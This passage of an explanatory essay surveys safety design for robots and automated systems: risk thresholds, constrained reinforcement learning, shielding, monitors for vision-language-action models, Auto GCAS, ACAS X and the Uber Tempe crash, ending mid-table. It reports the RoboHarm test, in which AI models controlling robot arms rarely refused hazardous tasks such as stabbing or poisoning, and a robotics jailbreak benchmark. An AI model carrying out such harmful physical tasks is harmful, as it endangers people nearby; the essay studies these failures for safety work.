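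Another, less discussed problem with strict priority is that collision probabilities are estimates. If the robot estimates the risk of two routes at 0.000100 and 0.000101, the difference is probably just error, but the robot must take the first route however much greater the reward for the second. Its decisions can therefore be close to random, even if it always moves.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) retells Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround", in which a robot is ordered to fetch fuel from a dangerous pool. Its laws tell it to obey humans and to protect itself, and it ends up running in circles around the pool. This paralysis occurs because the story has the robot weigh the two laws against each other, and at a certain distance from the pool they balance. The laws as written rank obedience above self-protection,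 so a robot that applied them strictly would have fetched the fuel.

The usual reply to the paralysis objection is to give safety priority only above a tolerable level of risk. The robot then treats every option at or below that threshold as equally safe and chooses the one with the highest reward. With a threshold of 0.0005, it takes the slow route, just as it did with a limit on risk.

The two rules differ when no option is tolerable. Suppose the robot is skidding, and the probability of collision is 0.002 if it brakes and 0.004 if it swerves. A limit of 0.0005 rules out both options and leaves no action to choose. Strict priority with a threshold selects braking, because it always ranks the lower-risk option higher when the risks are above the threshold.

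A drawback of the threshold is that the robot gets no credit for reducing a risk that is already below it. It would choose a route with a risk of 0.0004 and a reward of 8.1 over the slow route, accepting four times the risk for almost no benefit. Designers can fix this by adding a weighted penalty for risk below the threshold, so that the robot weighs small risks against the task but does not accept large ones in exchange for more reward.

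### Who sets the threshold?

People have to set the threshold, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. In research, the experimenters choose it before training begins. For a commercial robot, the manufacturer chooses it unless a regulator or standards body has already set a limit, as ISO has for contact forces. A manufacturer that chooses its own threshold has a conflict of interest, because it gains from faster deliveries while pedestrians bear much of the risk.

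A threshold for one trip can also look stricter than it is. If a company has 1,000 robots that each make 20 trips a day, a risk of 0.0001 per trip means about two collisions a day, and the limit of 0.0005 would allow about ten. A regulator would probably care more about these totals than about the risk of a single trip.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. *Constrained* reinforcement learning adds a limit on harm. The program looks for a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, that solves

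$$\max_\pi \; E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d.$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $c_t$ is the safety cost (for example, 1 for each collision), and $d$ is the safety budget. The discount $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. $E$ means an average over many runs.

The standard way to solve this is to turn it back into a weighted sum. The program trains on $r - \lambda c$ and adjusts the penalty $\lambda$ as it goes, raising it when the average of $c$ is above the limit the designer chose and lowering it when the average is below.

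In the delivery example, suppose the limit is 0.0005 and the penalty starts at 1,000. The robot takes the fast route, which is over the limit, so the penalty rises. Once it passes 2,222, the robot switches to the slow route, which is under the limit, so the penalty falls and the robot switches back. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) lists this kind of oscillation among the method's known weaknesses.

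A more serious weakness is that the limit applies only to the average risk across trips. If the robot may choose at random, its best policy is to take the fast route on 44% of trips and the slow route on the rest. The average risk is then 0.0005, which meets the limit, and the average reward is about 8.9 instead of 8. But each trip on the fast route carries twice the permitted risk.

The same is true of harm that actually happens. A hundred trips with a safety cost of 1 each have the same average as 99 trips with a cost of 0 and one with a cost of 100. A limit on the average therefore permits individual violations, including severe ones. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for robots, instead reports how severe the worst violation was. This measure would distinguish a robot that brushes a table ten times from one that hits somebody hard once.

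### Shielding

A *shield* is a safety filter that prevents a learning agent from taking unsafe actions, instead of penalising it for them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two versions. One gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from at each step. The other lets the agent choose freely and replaces the chosen action only if it is unsafe.

The shield needs a model of the environment to determine which actions are safe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this in small grid worlds, including one where the agent must cross a slippery cliff without falling into lava. Software converts the grid into a probabilistic model and, once before training, calculates the lowest achievable probability of falling into the lava. The user sets the shield's risk threshold. In another grid, an adversary chases the agent, and the shield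 assumes that the adversary always makes the worst possible move. The agent can then learn the task without having to discover by trial and error how to escape.

A threshold on each action does not limit the risk of the whole trip. If each permitted action can add an independent accident risk of up to 0.05%, an agent that takes 1,000 actions could have a 39% chance of an accident. Modeling the environment is also harder outside the laboratory. A grid world has a few hundred states and known rules, but nobody can write down every state of a family kitchen.

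Shielding also leaves the agent's objectives unchanged. An agent that has always trained behind a shield may never have practised avoiding lava, so engineers cannot assume it is safe to remove the shield afterwards.

### Learning a ranking, and rulebooks for driving

*Lexicographic* reinforcement learning trains an agent directly on ranked objectives. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse, Hammond and colleagues developed algorithms that maximise a first reward, then maximise a second without reducing the first. They proved that the algorithms converge to the best policy under the ranking and used them to impose safety constraints.

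Thresholds make the learning problem harder. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent judges an action by the value of the state it leads to. With a threshold on total risk, the best action also depends on how much of the tolerable risk the agent has already used, and the state may not record that. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, found that earlier methods had practical problems, including agents that never reached their goal. The learning algorithm, not the ranking, caused those agents to fail. They proposed fixes and a new algorithm, which they tested on benchmark problems.

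Driving involves many more than two objectives. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that nuTonomy used on its self-driving cars. A *rulebook* is a set of prioritized rules, each of which measures how badly a possible outcome violates it. One outcome beats another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-priority rule less.

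For example, suppose a fallen branch blocks a car's lane. The rules, from highest to lowest priority, are to avoid collisions, to stay out of the oncoming lane and to arrive on time:

| Outcome | Collision | Time in oncoming lane | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for someone to move the branch | None | 0 s | 30 min |
| Drive round it when the road is clear | None | 4 s | 0 min |

The car waits because, under this ranking, four seconds in the wrong lane count as worse than any delay. A traffic rule keeps the car waiting, and the collision rule plays no part. A designer could add an exception for blocked lanes or rank punctuality higher. A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked, but the designer then needs another way to choose between waiting and using the wrong lane.

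Rulebooks can avoid the paralysis of the delivery example, depending on how they measure violations. If the collision rule counts a violation only when the car passes within a metre of someone, every path with more clearance scores zero and the lower-ranked rules decide between them. The one-metre limit then serves as the tolerable-risk threshold. Censi and colleagues present rulebooks as a way to combine demands from law, ethics and local culture, so the right order may differ between countries.

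### Robots that follow instructions in words

A *vision-language-action model* is a neural network that receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the bowl" and produces the robot's movements. Developers train most of these models to complete tasks, with no separate objective for safety.

SafeVLA, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies constrained reinforcement learning to such a model. Tayal and Nambi compared it with three alternatives in simulation: a model without safety training, a method based on control barrier functions, and their own method, ShieldVLA. Each cell below gives the share of 200 runs in which the robot reached its goal without any safety violation, followed by the average safety cost per run:

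| Method | Wheeled robot in a cluttered room | Household navigation | Household fetching | Arm reaching past an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 30% / 22.2 | 45% / 13.2 | 15% / 14.1 | 10% / 45.0 |
| SafeVLA | 34% / 14.6 | 59% / 1.8 | 34% / 9.0 | 34% / 13.4 |
| Barrier-function method | 38% / 12.1 | 24% / 1.2 | 18% / 6.3 | 29% / 6.8 |
| ShieldVLA | 54% / 6.9 | 68% / 1.4 | 49% / 5.5 | 45% / 3.5 |

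SafeVLA improved on the untrained model in every column of the table, and in household navigation it cut the safety cost by 86%. The barrier-function method had the lowest safety cost there but less than half of SafeVLA's success rate, so choosing a robot by safety cost alone would have led to the wrong choice for most purposes.

ShieldVLA comes close to strict priority by using a threshold. During training, a second network called a *critic* estimates the smallest safety margin the robot will have from then on if it behaves as safely as it can. The robot trains only on the task reward when that estimate is above a small buffer, and only on getting back to safety when it is below.

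Tayal and Nambi also tested priority directly against weighting. They kept the same critic for the wheeled robot but used its estimate as a penalty in a weighted sum. Clean successes fell from 54% to 33%, and the safety cost rose from 6.9 to 7.8. This supports using a threshold, although the result comes from one simulated room.

The critic's definition of danger comes from another AI model, which scores camera images on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. The researchers set each question's weight by hand, with 5 for contact and 2 for a partly hidden obstacle. The method therefore still relies on weights to define danger, even though its objective no longer contains them.

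### Adding a filter to a trained model

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a safety filter called AEGIS after the unchanged model. AEGIS uses a general vision-language model to identify the one object most likely to be in the way, because an ordinary filter would treat every object as an obstacle, including the cup the robot is supposed to pick up. It locates that object with depth cameras, draws one ellipsoid around it and another around the robot's gripper, and changes the original model's commands as little as possible to keep the two apart.

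The team tested AEGIS on π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model, in 1,600 simulated episodes with household objects in the arm's way:

| Group of tasks | Success without filter | Success with filter | Episodes with a collision, without filter | Episodes with a collision, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 59.3% | 68.5% | 86.0% | 32.0% |
| Goal | 60.0% | 82.8% | 80.0% | 23.5% |
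| Object | 57.5% | 72.5% | 82.0% | 28.7% |
| Long | 54.3% | 46.3% | 83.5% | 40.2% |
| Average | 57.8% | 67.5% | 82.9% | 31.1% |

In three of the four groups, the filter made the robot safer and more successful. If the arm knocks over a carton, the carton may hide the object the robot needs, so avoiding the collision helps the task.

Success fell by eight percentage points in the long tasks. Hu and colleagues observed that avoiding an obstacle can push the arm into positions rare in the model's training data, such as unusually high above the table. The model may then behave erratically and never get back to the task. This could explain the drop, because a long task gives the filter more chances to push the arm off course.

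A run could count as a success even if the robot hit something on the way, so the averages don't show exactly what share of runs were both successful and free of collisions. That share must lie between 36% and 68% with the filter, and it was at most 17% without it. The filter therefore at least doubled the share.

The robot collided in almost a third of the episodes, although the filter has a mathematical proof of safety. The proof assumes that AEGIS has identified the right obstacle and that the ellipsoid covers all of it. But the vision-language model sometimes identified the wrong object, and the software sometimes trimmed away part of the obstacle along with stray measurements. The filter also protects only the gripper, so the robot's elbow can still hit things.

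### Written rules for robots

Some dangers have little to do with distance. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the examples of putting a soft toy on a hot stove and serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. They call avoiding such harms *semantic safety*. They give the robot's AI model a *constitution*, a list of rules in ordinary language, and have the model check each instruction against it.

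To test this, they built the ASIMOV benchmark from hospital injury reports and images altered to include hazards. In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Judgements made under the best constitution, which an AI model had written from data, agreed with people's 84.3% of the time. Agreement was lower with human-written rules and with no rules.

In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) extended the benchmark to a particular robot's physical limits. They gave a model a rule such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg" and asked it to point to the objects in a picture that it could safely lift. The leading models of September 2025 broke the rules in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The best models identified the likely injury in a written scenario about 92% of the time, but all the models did worse with video, which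 is closer to what a robot receives.

Training on only 200 examples greatly reduced the violation rate of one of Google's robotics models, making it lower than any other model's, with no significant change in how accurately it pointed. This is evidence that a model can learn to follow safety rules without getting worse at its task, at least when the task is pointing at pictures.

These models are now several generations old. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, from July 2026, reports significant gains in following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), Google DeepMind released another benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, in November 2026 and reported 99.5% resistance to attempts to trick its Gemini 4 Argon model.

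A test on real robot arms was much less reassuring. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on RoboHarm, a benchmark that the group Robocurve published in September 2026. The researchers gave three models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, control of a pair of arms and asked them to carry out five hazardous tasks. The models explicitly refused 22 times in 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. The number of refusals is not a violation rate, because a model that doesn't refuse may still fail to do the harm. But the results do show that a model that refuses one dangerous request may accept most others.

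### Can a learned preference replace a separate monitor?

The case for relying on learned safety is stronger than it was a few years ago. A monitor that measures distance cannot recognise a hazard such as a peanut allergy. A robot that has learned to avoid hazards can plan a path around them from the start, whereas a filter intervenes late and may push the robot into situations it has never practised. ShieldVLA, which runs without a filter, had more clean successes than the barrier-function method in every test. A separate monitor may also depend on learning. AEGIS uses a learned model to find the obstacle, and its proof does not protect against that model's errors.

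The main counterargument is that a preference for safety only works on dangers the robot has perceived. If the network misses a child, ranking the child's safety first doesn't help. A monitor with a separate, simple obstacle detector, such as Perception Simplex, can still brake.

Learned preferences can also weaken when conditions change. When Tayal and Nambi altered both the colours and the lighting in the wheeled robot's room, the average safety cost rose from 14.6 to 22.7 for SafeVLA and from 6.9 to 10.7 for ShieldVLA. In household navigation, ShieldVLA's cost fell under the same changes. Nobody can yet predict which will happen in a new building, whereas the braking distance of a robot with a working scanner does not depend on wall colour.

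Developers do not offer their models as replacements for a monitor. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's official description of its model, tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including in healthcare and transport. The company's robotics models can stop when a person enters their working area, but its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes this feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, argues that passing an ASIMOV test is necessary but does not certify the whole machine or establish what it may do at a particular site.

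The evidence favours keeping the monitor wherever engineers can define the danger by distance, speed or force. Learned safety is still worth having because the monitor then acts less often. If a robot steers towards a person in one encounter in 1,000, and an independent monitor misses one such case in 1,000, both fail about once in a million encounters. But if the robot and the monitor share a camera that fails once in 10,000 encounters, the combination cannot be expected to fail less often than the camera.

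No simple monitor exists for dangers like the peanuts. A designer can instead add a second AI model to check the first, restrict the robot to jobs where such mistakes are unlikely to hurt anyone, or have a person approve the risky steps.

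## What do false alarms and caution cost?

Protective responses have drawbacks even when they work. A delivery robot that stops for a shadow arrives late, and a car that brakes hard for nothing may cause a rear-end collision. Designers therefore have to decide how likely a danger must be before the monitor acts.

### When is it worth intervening?

Suppose a monitor estimates a probability $p$ that a danger is real. If it acts and there is no danger, the false alarm costs $C_F$. If it does nothing and the danger is real, the missed detection costs $C_M$. On average, acting costs $(1-p)C_F$ and doing nothing costs $pC_M$. Acting is cheaper when $pC_M > (1-p)C_F$, or

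$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

If a missed detection is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for braking is about 0.1%, so the machine should brake even if it estimates a 99.8% chance that nothing is there. The same formula can be used to calculate the ratio from the threshold. A company whose car brakes only when the probability of hitting someone is above 10% is treating a missed pedestrian as only nine times as bad as a needless stop.

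This version assumes that the response always works and costs nothing when the danger is real. Hard braking jolts the passengers either way, and it may come too late. If the response costs $C_F$ every time and prevents a fraction $e$ of the harm, the condition becomes

$$p > \frac{C_F}{e\,C_M}.$$

Waiting usually improves the estimate of $p$, because the sensors collect more data. But it lowers $e$, because less time remains to brake or turn. The designer has to decide how long the system should wait for stronger evidence before it acts.

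### A hundred false alarms for one real danger

Even an accurate monitor will produce mostly false alarms if real dangers are rare. Suppose one moment in 100,000 is dangerous. A monitor catches every danger but also fires in 0.1% of safe moments. In 100,000 moments it gives one correct alarm and about 100 false ones, so the probability that any given alarm is real is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 100} \approx 1\%.$$

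If each moment lasts a second, the monitor gives a false alarm about every 17 minutes, and a real danger arises about once every 28 hours.

The monitor can still be useful. If a missed detection is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a 1% chance that an alarm is real is well above the threshold for responding, and the machine should respond every time. If a missed detection is only 50 times as bad, the threshold is about 2%, and ignoring the alarms would be better.

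False alarms do more harm when a person can switch the monitor off. Someone who has sat through a hundred needless stops may disable it, and it then can't detect any real faults or collisions.

One remedy is to require two alarms in a row. If the errors were independent, false alarms would fall to one for every ten real dangers. But a shadow that triggers a false alarm from a camera will probably trigger another a tenth of a second later, and the second check takes time the machine may need for braking.

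### Why Auto GCAS ranks avoiding the ground last

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, rescued the unconscious F-16 student in 2016. Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed it to stop pilots from flying working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

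The system has three requirements, which Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, lists in order of priority:

1. *Do no harm.* The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. *Do not interfere.* Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, manoeuvre in combat and fly in close formation.
3. *Prevent collisions.* The system must steer the aircraft away from the ground.

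FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes an effort to build open-source versions, explains why a system that exists only to prevent collisions follows this order. The system switches itself off if it cannot verify which way up the aircraft is, because its manoeuvre might pull the aircraft into the ground. Pilots will switch it off if it keeps taking control when there is no danger, and a needless "fly-up" can distract or disorient a pilot who was flying safely.

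Ranking non-interference above collision avoidance can therefore save more pilots. Suppose one system would prevent every crash, but pilots turn it off on one flight in ten. If crashes are equally likely on all flights, it prevents 90% of them. A system that misses 2% of crashes but always stays on prevents 98%. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, Auto GCAS can prevent that same share of these F-16 crashes.

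Applying the requirements in strict order of priority would keep the system from ever acting, because a violent pull-up always carries some risk of harm. The requirements make sense as tests that allow a tolerable level of risk, like the threshold that lets the delivery robot leave its parking place.

### Waiting until the last moment

Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts what would happen if it began its escape manoeuvre now. On a fighter, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS details* sets out the steps for the open-source version:

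1. The software predicts the escape path from the aircraft's position, speed, bank angle and weight, the wind and other readings.
2. It draws a circle around each point on the path, as wide as the uncertainty in position, and looks up the highest ground inside the circle on a stored map.
3. It adds a buffer of a couple of hundred feet for errors in the satellite position, the prediction and the map, and for the height lost while the computer works.
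4. If the path dips below the ground plus the buffer, the software calls for the manoeuvre. Before sending the command, it checks for faults in its own equipment and for normal descents such as a landing, and cancels the manoeuvre if it finds either.

Slower aircraft cannot climb as steeply as fighters, but they can turn in less space. The open-source version therefore predicts three paths, a straight climb and a climbing turn to each side. It intervenes only when the last clear path is about to be blocked, and then flies that path.

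Earlier systems intervened at a set altitude. Auto GCAS uses the time left before impact, as Air & Space Forces Magazine explains, because a set altitude may be too low for a fast, steep dive. The mathematics of a pull-up shows how much the dive angle matters. An aircraft diving at angle $\theta$ and constant speed $V$, and pulling $n$ times the force of gravity, loses this much height before it levels out:

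$$h = \frac{V^2}{g}\ln\left(\frac{n - \cos\theta}{n - 1}\right).$$

An aircraft pulling up at 250 metres per second and 5 g loses about 24 metres of altitude recovering from a 10-degree dive and about 750 metres from a 60-degree dive. Rolling upright first would add to both figures. A fixed trigger altitude of 750 metres would interrupt every low pass, and one of 24 metres would let a steeply diving aircraft crash. Predicting the recovery manoeuvre reduces both kinds of error, which changing the trigger altitude could not do.

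### Getting pilots to leave it on

Auto GCAS worked by the early 1990s, Shapiro writes, but the Air Force halted the programme because of an analysis of accident data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed that analysis and found that it counted accidents without counting flying hours. After adding the hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure. He calculated that every dollar spent on the system would save $65 worth of aircraft.

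Pilots did not want to give up control and feared nuisance alerts, according to Service to America Medals, an awards programme for US government employees. To study this, the developers had pilots fly at the ground in many manoeuvres, at different dive and bank angles. Such dives can show how long a pilot is willing to wait before recovering. If the system takes over before that point, the pilot will regard it as a nuisance.

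The main flight tests, which ended over Death Valley and the Sierra Nevada, included about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flying hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Shapiro reports 1,670 recoveries in 103 flights, with no failures. A rate of about one recovery every five minutes means the pilots were triggering the system on purpose. The tests are good evidence that the recoveries work, but weaker evidence of how often the system would interrupt an ordinary flight.

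Auto GCAS saved its first pilot weeks after the Air Force installed it, which changed many minds. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the system has saved 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's page gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) adds three F-22s, but Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* describes only one of them as completely confirmed. The best-supported total is therefore 13 aircraft, or 15 if all the F-22 incidents count.

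Some saves are hard to classify. Popular Science reports two incidents over Nevada in which the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery. The Air Force still credits the software with saving both pilots, because it started the pull-up while they were unconscious.

The FAA VAIL Project reports that F-16s with the system had no crashes of this kind in more than eight years. This is stronger evidence than the number of saves, which leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. Neither figure measures how many needless fly-ups pilots have had. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will begin installing the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, so the Navy evidently finds the record good enough.

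### Balancing collisions against alerts in ACAS X

Airliners carry equipment that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The widely used version, TCAS, follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed a successor, ACAS X, that handles false alarms differently. Its engineers assign a large penalty to a collision and a small penalty to each alert. A computer then works backwards from the moment the aircraft are closest to find the action with the lowest total penalty in every situation, a method called *dynamic programming*. The aircraft carries the results as a table and looks up the action during the flight.

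In a made-up example, five out of 1,000 encounters between aircraft will end in a collision if nobody acts. Thirty seconds before the closest approach, all 1,000 look alike. At 20 seconds, 900 are clearly safe, and the five collisions are among the other 100. At 10 seconds, only 20 still look risky. An alert prevents 99% of collisions if it comes at 30 seconds, 95% at 20 seconds and 60% at 10 seconds. One collision does as much harm as 1,000 alerts.

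| When the system alerts | Alerts | Collisions | Total cost, in alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 30 seconds | 1,000 | 0.05 | 1,050 |
| At 20 seconds, if still risky | 100 | 0.25 | 350 |
| At 10 seconds, if still risky | 20 | 2 | 2,020 |
| Never | 0 | 5 | 5,000 |

The computer starts at 10 seconds, where the penalty is 2,020 for alerting and 5,000 for staying silent. At 20 seconds, the penalty is 350 for alerting and 2,020 for waiting. At 30 seconds, it is 1,050 for alerting and 350 for waiting. The best policy is therefore to wait at 30 seconds and alert at 20.

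The same policy is best whenever a collision is considered between about 46 and 4,500 times as bad as an alert, so designers don't have to agree on an exact figure. But many people would consider an airliner crash much more than 4,500 times as bad, and pilots would then get an alert in every encounter under the formula.

Alerting pilots at 30 seconds instead of 20 would be a mistake if the extra alerts changed how they behave. If pilots obeyed every alert at 20 seconds but ignored one in twenty of the much more frequent alerts at 30 seconds, the earlier alerts would lead to about 0.30 collisions instead of 0.25. False alarms can therefore cause deaths as well as waste time, and using a model that treats them only as an inconvenience will lead to too many of them.

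In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level* (Zoldi, 2025) argues that ACAS X might have prevented the accident. But the collision happened only about 300 feet up, and TCAS does not tell pilots to climb or descend that close to the ground, where a wrong command could cause a crash. A new system would have to be reliable enough for its designers to let it give commands at that height.

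### How concern about false alarms affected the Uber crash

Auto GCAS waits until the last moment when its manoeuvre will still work. Uber's test car in Tempe also waited, to avoid braking for false alarms, but by the time it started waiting, braking within its own limits could no longer prevent the crash.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report on the crash, shows what the software made of the woman pushing her bicycle across the road:

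| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
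| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software lost her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber had reason to expect such crossings, because its test operators had met such pedestrians and its training covered them. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. At 1.2 seconds, that plan no longer worked, and the software began its one-second suppression of braking.

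Besides the suppression, Uber's software also limited *jerk*, the rate at which braking builds up, to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking of 7 metres per second squared, but it had only 1.2 seconds before impact. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that immediate braking within these limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 miles per hour to about 35. With a jerk limit of 20, which Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23.

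Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, with braking starting 1.4 seconds before impact, slightly before Uber's software recognised the emergency. The car missed her in 17, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a steady walking pace, so the simulation probably overstates the system's reliability. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a real XC90 at a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

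According to the final report, Uber disabled Volvo's system for two technical reasons. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. Uber had solved both problems by the time it resumed testing nine months later. Early coverage had suggested that false alarms were the reason. Fortune's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn’t Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018) cites a preliminary finding that the company wanted to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior".

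The operator was supposed to make up for these limits. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and on the day of the crash she was streaming a television show on her phone. During the trip, she looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. Five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely checked the cabin videos.

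The NTSB called this a typical effect of automation complacency. People are poor at monitoring automated systems for failures, especially when failures are rare. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. The software gave the operator no alert when it began suppressing the brakes, and it sounded one only 0.2 seconds before impact, when a person relying on it could have done almost nothing.

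Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable in principle. Of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the Uber car. The records do not link these to needless braking, but they show that sudden stops could be dangerous. Refusing to brake hard once a crash is unavoidable is much harder to defend, because danger is then almost certain and lowering the impact speed still prevents much of the harm.

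Uber removed the suppression after the crash and told investigators that false alarms had not increased, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. This suggests the suppression may have been unnecessary, but the evidence is limited because Uber was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour and had changed other parts of the software at the same time.

### Automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars

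Many new cars have *automatic emergency braking*, which applies the brakes if the driver does not respond to an imminent collision. According to a 2025 analysis by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers share data with the US government, the system cut crashes into the back of another vehicle by 46% in models from 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in models from 2021 to 2023.

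The benefit is smaller for people outside vehicles, with the same analysis finding a 9% reduction in crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and others. An earlier study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated a 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes but found no benefit on unlit roads at night. Track tests might suggest a much larger benefit. In European tests, a 2017 Volvo S90 travelling at up to 37 miles per hour avoided an adult dummy crossing its path, but real pedestrians also appear in the dark, from behind parked cars and in front of faster traffic.

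False braking has led to government investigations. In February 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened one into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints of unexpected braking, mostly from drivers using driver-assistance features. That is roughly one complaint for every 1,200 cars, though many drivers never report a false alarm. The agency also investigated Honda's emergency braking after complaints of needless activations, some of which alleged crashes and injuries. In 2024 it expanded that investigation to about 3 million vehicles.

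Complaints cannot establish whether a braking system does more harm than good, because they don't include the crashes it prevented. The large reduction in rear-end crashes suggests that the benefit is much greater than the harm on average. A model with unusually frequent false braking could still be dangerous, especially on a motorway when the driver behind is following closely.

### What caution costs a robot

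For robots, the most common drawback of caution is lost time. Bricher and Müller's camera system cut cycle time by up to 15%, so the same work took up to 18% longer with conventional safety equipment.

A robot can lose much less output by slowing down than by stopping. If a worker is near a robot for 20% of a shift and the robot stops each time, it loses 20% of its output. If it runs at half speed instead, it loses 10%. This works only if half speed is slow enough for the distance between the robot and the worker.

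Needless stops can also prevent a machine from finishing its job. In simulation, Perception Simplex failed to complete nine out of ten routes because it kept braking for an obstacle in the neighbouring lane.

How much time the delivery robot loses to a false alarm depends mostly on what happens after the stop. Suppose it gets one false alarm every 1,000 seconds of driving. If it brakes, waits five seconds and accelerates gently back to 1.5 metres per second, it loses about seven seconds per alarm, less than 1% of its time. If a remote operator had to check it after each false alarm, with an average delay of five minutes, it would spend 23% of its time standing still. Lowering its speed to 1 metre per second would nearly halve its stopping distance, from 0.86 to 0.45 metres, but every trip would take 50% longer.

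## When does the safety response itself cause harm?

The delivery robot can stop almost anywhere on a pavement, so it can recover from most false alarms in a few seconds. Many machines lack such a simple response. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash. A protective response can also injure someone before the machine reaches its safe state.

### Choosing a safe state

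A robot arm bolted to the floor can usually stop safely, unless it is pressing on someone, but a stationary car may be in more danger than a moving one. Suppose a driver approaches a stationary car at 30 metres per second, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. She needs about 109 metres to stop. If a bend hides the car until she is 80 metres away, she will hit it at about 20 metres per second, or more than 70 kilometres per hour.

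A walking robot needs power to stay upright, so an emergency stop that cuts the power may make it fall. A rigid pole 1.3 metres tall, about the height of a small humanoid, takes roughly 1.1 seconds to fall from a lean of 5 degrees, and its top hits the ground at about 6 metres per second. A robot whose joints go limp would crumple instead of toppling like the pole, but it could still injure someone beside it.

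A gentler response is to put both feet on the ground, crouch and then cut the power. The motors and the balance controller have to keep working for another second or more to do this. The safe stop then depends on some of the robot's most complex software, and if that software has failed, the robot may be unable to lower itself gently. Keeping people further away than the robot's height protects them whether it crouches or falls, but rules out jobs where the robot works beside someone.

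A machine with a fault does not always have to stop. It can also continue with reduced ability, or continue in full. Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, divided its cars' faults into five levels:

| Fault | Response |
|---|---|
| Harmless for now | Keep working until the end of the shift |
| Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, then go for repair |
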